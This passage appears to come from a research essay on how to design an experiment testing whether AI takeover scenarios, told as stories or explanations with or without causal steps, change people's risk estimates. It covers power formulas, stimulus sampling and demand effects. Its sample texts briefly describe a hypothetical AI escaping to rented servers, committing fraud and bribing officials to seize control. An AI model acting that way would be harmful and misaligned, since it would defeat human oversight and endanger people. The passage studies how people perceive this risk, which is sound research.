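Emphasizing ethics worked as well as emphasizing competition, regardless of party. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI responded more. Similarly, newcomers to AI risk changed their estimates most at Harvard. Offices in legislatures with fewer staff and shorter sessions, which have fewer resources to study AI, responded less.

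A click shows interest in a subject but not necessarily support for regulation. A legislator may open a story about a wrongful arrest and still oppose any restriction on the police. Staff members may also have done much of the clicking. The narratives concerned a real arrest and a real rivalry, so legislators did not have to accept a speculative premise. An email about an AI takeover might draw more clicks out of curiosity and still damage the sender's credibility.

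The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had heard much about AI. Many now receive warnings from constituents, companies and researchers, so an email with a story may no longer stand out.

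## What a direct test would have to look like

Studies comparing stories about AI with arguments have usually used texts that also differ in author, length or subject. A direct test would vary only whether a text gives the causal steps of a takeover and whether it is an explanation or a story. Combining these features in a factorial design gives four kinds of text. Participants would be randomly assigned to read one of the four or a control text that doesn't warn of anything.

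### Four texts and a control

| | No causal steps | Causal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Because companies are building AI systems that are more capable than people and do not know how to give them reliable goals, such systems could permanently take control of the world from humanity. | An AI system more capable than people could copy itself to rented servers, earn money by fraud, bribe officials for weapons, and in the end permanently take control of the world from humanity. |
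| Story | Lena, an engineer, had warned her company for years that nobody knew how to give its AI reliable goals, and she wept on the night it permanently took control of the world from humanity. | Lena, an engineer, saw the AI copy itself to rented servers, earn money by fraud and bribe officials for weapons, and she wept on the night it permanently took control of the world from humanity. |

The texts in a real experiment would be longer, perhaps 600 words, but they would also have to match in length and ending. These sentences each have 33 to 35 words and end with the same catastrophe. The story without steps is the hardest to write, because a plot consists of events. In that story, Lena warns her company and weeps, but the reader never learns how the AI gained control.

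To measure the effect of causal steps, a researcher compares the two texts in each row and averages the differences. Suppose adding steps raises concern by 0.05 SD in an explanation and by 0.15 SD in a story. The average effect of steps is then 0.10 SD. The difference between the two effects is also 0.10 SD, and statisticians call it an interaction. It would mean steps raise concern more in a story, as one would expect if absorbed readers object less to each step.

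If a text of fixed length describes causal steps, it has to leave something else out. All four texts could open with the same 200 words of general premises. The rest of each text would either describe the steps or develop the premises without naming any events. A writer with two minutes of someone's attention has to make the same choice.

Every text also needs the same byline and reading level. Researchers should tell all participants that they are reading about a possible future. Otherwise, a story in the past tense may sound more certain than an explanation full of "could". A separate group can rate each text beforehand on how severe the danger seems and how good the writing is. The texts don't have to be equally moving, because feelings may be part of how a story persuades.

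The control text could be about AI and music, like the one AI Impacts used, but researchers shouldn't introduce it as an argument that AI threatens humanity.

### How many readers it would take

The standard formula for comparing two groups is:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80 percent power, meaning it would detect a difference of size d four times out of five. For a difference of 0.2 SD, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or about 390 people per group. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people.

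An interaction involves four averages instead of two, and each adds its own chance error, so a 4 replaces the 2 at the start of the formula.

| What the researcher wants to detect | Size | People per group | Total without the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text against another | 0.2 SD | 390 | 780 |
| One text against another | 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| Steps against no steps, averaged over explanations and stories | 0.1 SD | 780 in each of four | 3,140 |
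| Whether steps work better in a story (interaction) | 0.1 SD | 3,140 in each of four | 12,540 |

An effect of 0.1 SD is a realistic target, because Ward and colleagues found that adding an individual victim made a difference of at most about that size, and adding causal steps may not make a larger one.

The main AI Impacts poll had about 45 readers per message. Solving the formula for d gives 2.8 × √(2/45), so a comparison of two messages could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 SD. That is at least twice the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk compared with no headlines. The effects of two arguments for the same conclusion probably differ by much less.

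### Asking the same question before and after

Researchers need fewer participants if they also ask about the danger before participants read the text, because they can then account for each person's initial view. But participants may remember their first answer and stick to it.

In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (2025), Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler repeated six political science experiments with 13,163 Americans and randomly varied whether participants answered a question once or twice. Asking twice shrank the effects by about 20 percent on average but cut the typical margin of error roughly in half. An earlier study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston had found no shrinkage.

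Three of the six experiments gave different messages to different people, as a test of takeover texts would. In those three, asking twice shrank effects by 21 percent and the margin of error by a median of 41 percent, which implies that the design needs about 56 percent as many people as asking once (0.59² / 0.79²). Detecting the interaction would then take about 1,750 readers per text type instead of 3,140. The saving could be smaller for AI takeover, because people may give unstable answers to a question they have never thought about.

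Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage, though Jordan and colleagues tested only gaps within a single survey. Typed answers avoid the accidental changes that sliders produce, but respondents can more easily repeat their first answer.

A good compromise is to ask a random half of the participants how concerned they are before they read. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), about half the readers of several essays on AI risk answered questions beforehand, and concern rose by an average of 0.5 points on a 1-to-10 scale. If causal steps have a similar effect in both halves of the new experiment, asking beforehand probably did not distort the result.

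### One text cannot represent all scenarios

Suppose the experiment used only the four texts about Lena and the rented servers, and the versions with steps were more persuasive. That could be because causal steps persuade people, or because fraud and bribery happen to be a believable route to power. Adding participants would not show which explanation is right, because they would all read about the same route.

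Wells and Windschitl (1999) showed in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that even psychologists overlook this problem. They gave students and professors a description of an invented study in which one man and one woman asked strangers for directions. Strangers helped the man more, and the fictional researcher concluded that people withhold directions from women. When the description called the two a "male accomplice" and a "female accomplice", fewer than 15 percent of the professors objected that one man cannot represent all men. When it called them Frank and Judy, 63 percent did. Similarly, "stories persuade better than arguments" would sound like a general finding even if the study had compared only the Sable story with Stuart Russell's essay.

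Wells and Windschitl also describe an experiment in which 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults served as witnesses. Their perceived credibility varied much more within each age group than between the groups. A researcher who happened to pick a convincing child and a hesitant adult could conclude that children are more credible, even if adults generally are. Having more participants judge those two witnesses would make the wrong result look more certain.

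The remedy is to write all four versions for each of many takeover routes. More routes are necessary because, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* explains, adding participants typically cannot bring power close to 100 percent when the texts are only a sample. Suppose causal steps help by 0.1 SD on average, but this benefit varies across routes with an SD of 0.1. By the logic of the formula above, a researcher would need about eight routes (2.8² × 0.1² / 0.1²) even with unlimited readers. With 3,140 readers per text type, twelve routes would give roughly 80 percent power to detect the average benefit.

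Researchers disagree about how many texts are enough. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten well-chosen ones can be plenty to check that an effect occurs for the supposed reason. The abstract of *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations suggesting that detecting smaller effects may take more than 100 images or sounds. Participants in that kind of research get tired from judging many items, but here each person would read one text, so adding routes would only take more writing time.

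How researchers choose the routes matters as much as how many they use, because an advocate of scenarios might pick the most believable routes. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, Simonsohn and two colleagues propose sorting possible materials into categories and sampling from each in a way others can reproduce. For takeover texts, researchers could collect routes from published scenarios, have a separate group rate how familiar each one is, and randomly draw four familiar, four intermediate and four exotic routes.

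Researchers should report the result for each takeover route, not just the average. Simonsohn reanalyzed a study with 20 pairs of short scenarios about whether it is acceptable to reveal someone's secret misconduct. The average effect was highly significant, but nearly half the pairs did not show it. The largest effect came from the pair about a man who cut himself on purpose, and Simonsohn suspects that respondents wanted to help him, not punish him. In a takeover experiment, an average near zero could hide a gain for familiar routes and an equal loss for exotic ones, which is roughly what one would expect from some of the research on typical examples.

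### Participants who guess the purpose or don't read

A participant who reads an alarming text and then answers questions about alarm may guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how much this matters, using five well-known experiments and more than 12,000 people. Telling some participants the hypothesis in advance barely changed the results. A 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis had an effect in some experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, but not in samples from another survey company.

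That is reassuring for large effects but less so for a difference of 0.1 SD. Mummolo and Peterson estimate that, under pessimistic assumptions, guessing could inflate an effect by two or three percentage points. If people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have an SD of 25 points, 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth used deliberate hints in 11 standard tasks to put bounds on how far such guessing could distort results, and the bounds averaged 0.13 SD.

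The bias largely cancels in the most important comparison, between takeover texts with and without steps. All four takeover texts warn of the same danger, so a participant who wants to please the researcher has the same reason to report more worry after any of them. The bias does not cancel in the comparison with the control text, which therefore needs more caution. Researchers can check for the bias by telling a random tenth of participants that they expect step-by-step accounts to cause more worry, and another tenth that they expect less.

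In *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), Gaurav Sood offers a less comforting explanation for Mummolo and Peterson's findings. People may fail to help the researcher because they are not paying attention. Mummolo and Peterson also found that many participants could not pick out the hypothesis minutes after reading it. Inattention would make every text in a test of takeover scenarios look less persuasive than it is, because people who skim a scenario hardly take it in.

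Attention checks help, but they have to come before random assignment, because excluding people afterward could make the groups differ, as in the experiment with letters from 2050. The choice of survey company matters too. Jordan and colleagues dropped 681 people from one company's sample for failing at least two of six quality checks, but only 38 from another's.

### Why a story works is harder to test

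After the main questions, participants should fill in the transportation scale, rate perceived realism, and say whether the text explained how an AI could take over. These manipulation checks show whether the texts differed as intended. If the stories were no more absorbing than the explanations, an equal effect on belief would reveal little about whether absorption persuades people.

Researchers could also use the same ratings to try to explain the result. A mediation analysis estimates how much of a text's effect passes through something else, such as perceived realism. Researchers measure how much the text raised perceived realism and how strongly perceived realism correlates with belief among people who read the same text. They then multiply the two to get the part of the effect that supposedly passed through realism.

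The problem is that participants were randomly assigned a text but not a realism rating. Suppose half the participants are calm about technology and half are uneasy, and their average answers are as follows (the figures are invented).

| Text | Calm readers | Uneasy readers |
|---|---|---|
| Without steps | Realism 3.0, risk 10% | Realism 4.0, risk 20% |
| With steps | Realism 3.5, risk 15% | Realism 4.5, risk 25% |

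Causal steps raise realism by half a point and perceived likelihood by 5 percentage points. Among people who read the same text, each additional point of realism goes with a perceived likelihood 10 percentage points higher. The analysis multiplies 0.5 by 10 to get 5 points, so it attributes the whole effect to realism. But uneasiness could explain the entire link between realism and perceived likelihood within each row, and the steps may have raised perceived likelihood in another way, such as by reminding people of a news report. Ward and colleagues' estimate that vividness explained about two thirds of their effect rests on the same assumption, that nothing else influenced both ratings.

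A better approach is to randomize the supposed cause as well. Half the readers of each text with steps could get extra sentences explaining why nobody noticed the AI copying itself, which should make the story more realistic. Asking readers to search for difficult words, as Green and Brock did, could reduce absorption. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (Bullock, Green and Ha, 2010) argues that experiments cannot remove every threat to conclusions about mechanisms. For example, the extra sentences might make the AI seem more cunning as well as the events more realistic. A researcher would still learn whether the extra sentences make the text more persuasive, which is what a scenario writer needs to know.

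### Newcomers, skeptics and the following month

Newcomers to AI risk may respond differently from people with firm opinions, so participants, unlike the Harvard audience, should say beforehand how much they have heard about the subject. Testing whether steps affect newcomers and informed people differently means estimating another interaction. If half the sample falls into each category, about 3,140 people in each of the four groups would again be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 SD.

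People whose first estimate is 90 percent will often give a lower one the second time, whatever they read in between. Researchers should compare them with people in the control group who started equally high, or they may mistake the drop for backlash against the scenario.

A follow-up about four weeks later would show whether the effects last. If an effect of 0.1 SD fades to 0.05 SD, then by the formula, detecting it takes about 6,270 people on each side of the comparison. The full design has that many for comparing all texts with steps to all texts without them, but only if everybody comes back. If 70 percent return, the smallest effect it can detect is about 0.06 SD. Researchers also have to check whether readers of the most frightening texts return less often than other participants. These figures apply to the texts actually tested, and variation among routes makes it harder to generalize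 to other scenarios.

Some participants should answer the main questions for the first time in the follow-up, rather than immediately after reading, so that their answers cannot reflect a wish to stay consistent with earlier ones.

### What each result would mean

Researchers should name one main outcome in advance. Perceived likelihood is the best choice, since the dispute over mechanisms is about whether people believe the danger is real. Secondary outcomes would be concern, policy support and a costly action, such as participants donating part of their payment to a campaign.

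| Result for perceived likelihood | What it would support | What it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Steps raise it in both explanations and stories | People find the danger more believable when they know how it could happen | The view that general premises persuade just as well |
| Stories raise it more than explanations, with or without steps | Story form persuades by itself | The view that a missing mechanism is the main obstacle |
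| Steps help only in a story | Writing takeover scenarios as full narratives | Publishing bare lists of steps |
| All four texts raise it about equally | Any clear warning works | Both the case for scenarios and the case against them |
| Steps raise it less than no steps, but above the control group | Using abstract arguments | The demand for a mechanism, though this is not backlash |
| Texts with steps leave it below the control group | The warning that scenarios backfire | Publishing such scenarios for this audience |

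Researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference still counts as "about equally," because a small experiment can miss almost any difference. With twelve routes and the variation assumed earlier, the margin of error for the effect of steps would be about 0.07 SD, so a result close to zero would rule out a benefit of 0.1 SD.

If familiar routes make takeover seem more likely and exotic ones make it seem less likely, advocates and critics of scenarios could both be right about the examples they have in mind. Advocates could then keep using stories, but would have reason to rewrite the Sable story around a cyberattack.

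The results for informed skeptics should be examined separately, since they most often ask how a takeover would happen. If steps persuade newcomers but not skeptics, a scenario may be useful for reaching the public without answering the critics who demanded it. If steps raise perceived likelihood for everyone but don't raise policy support, campaigners would have to look for another obstacle, perhaps doubts that regulation would work.
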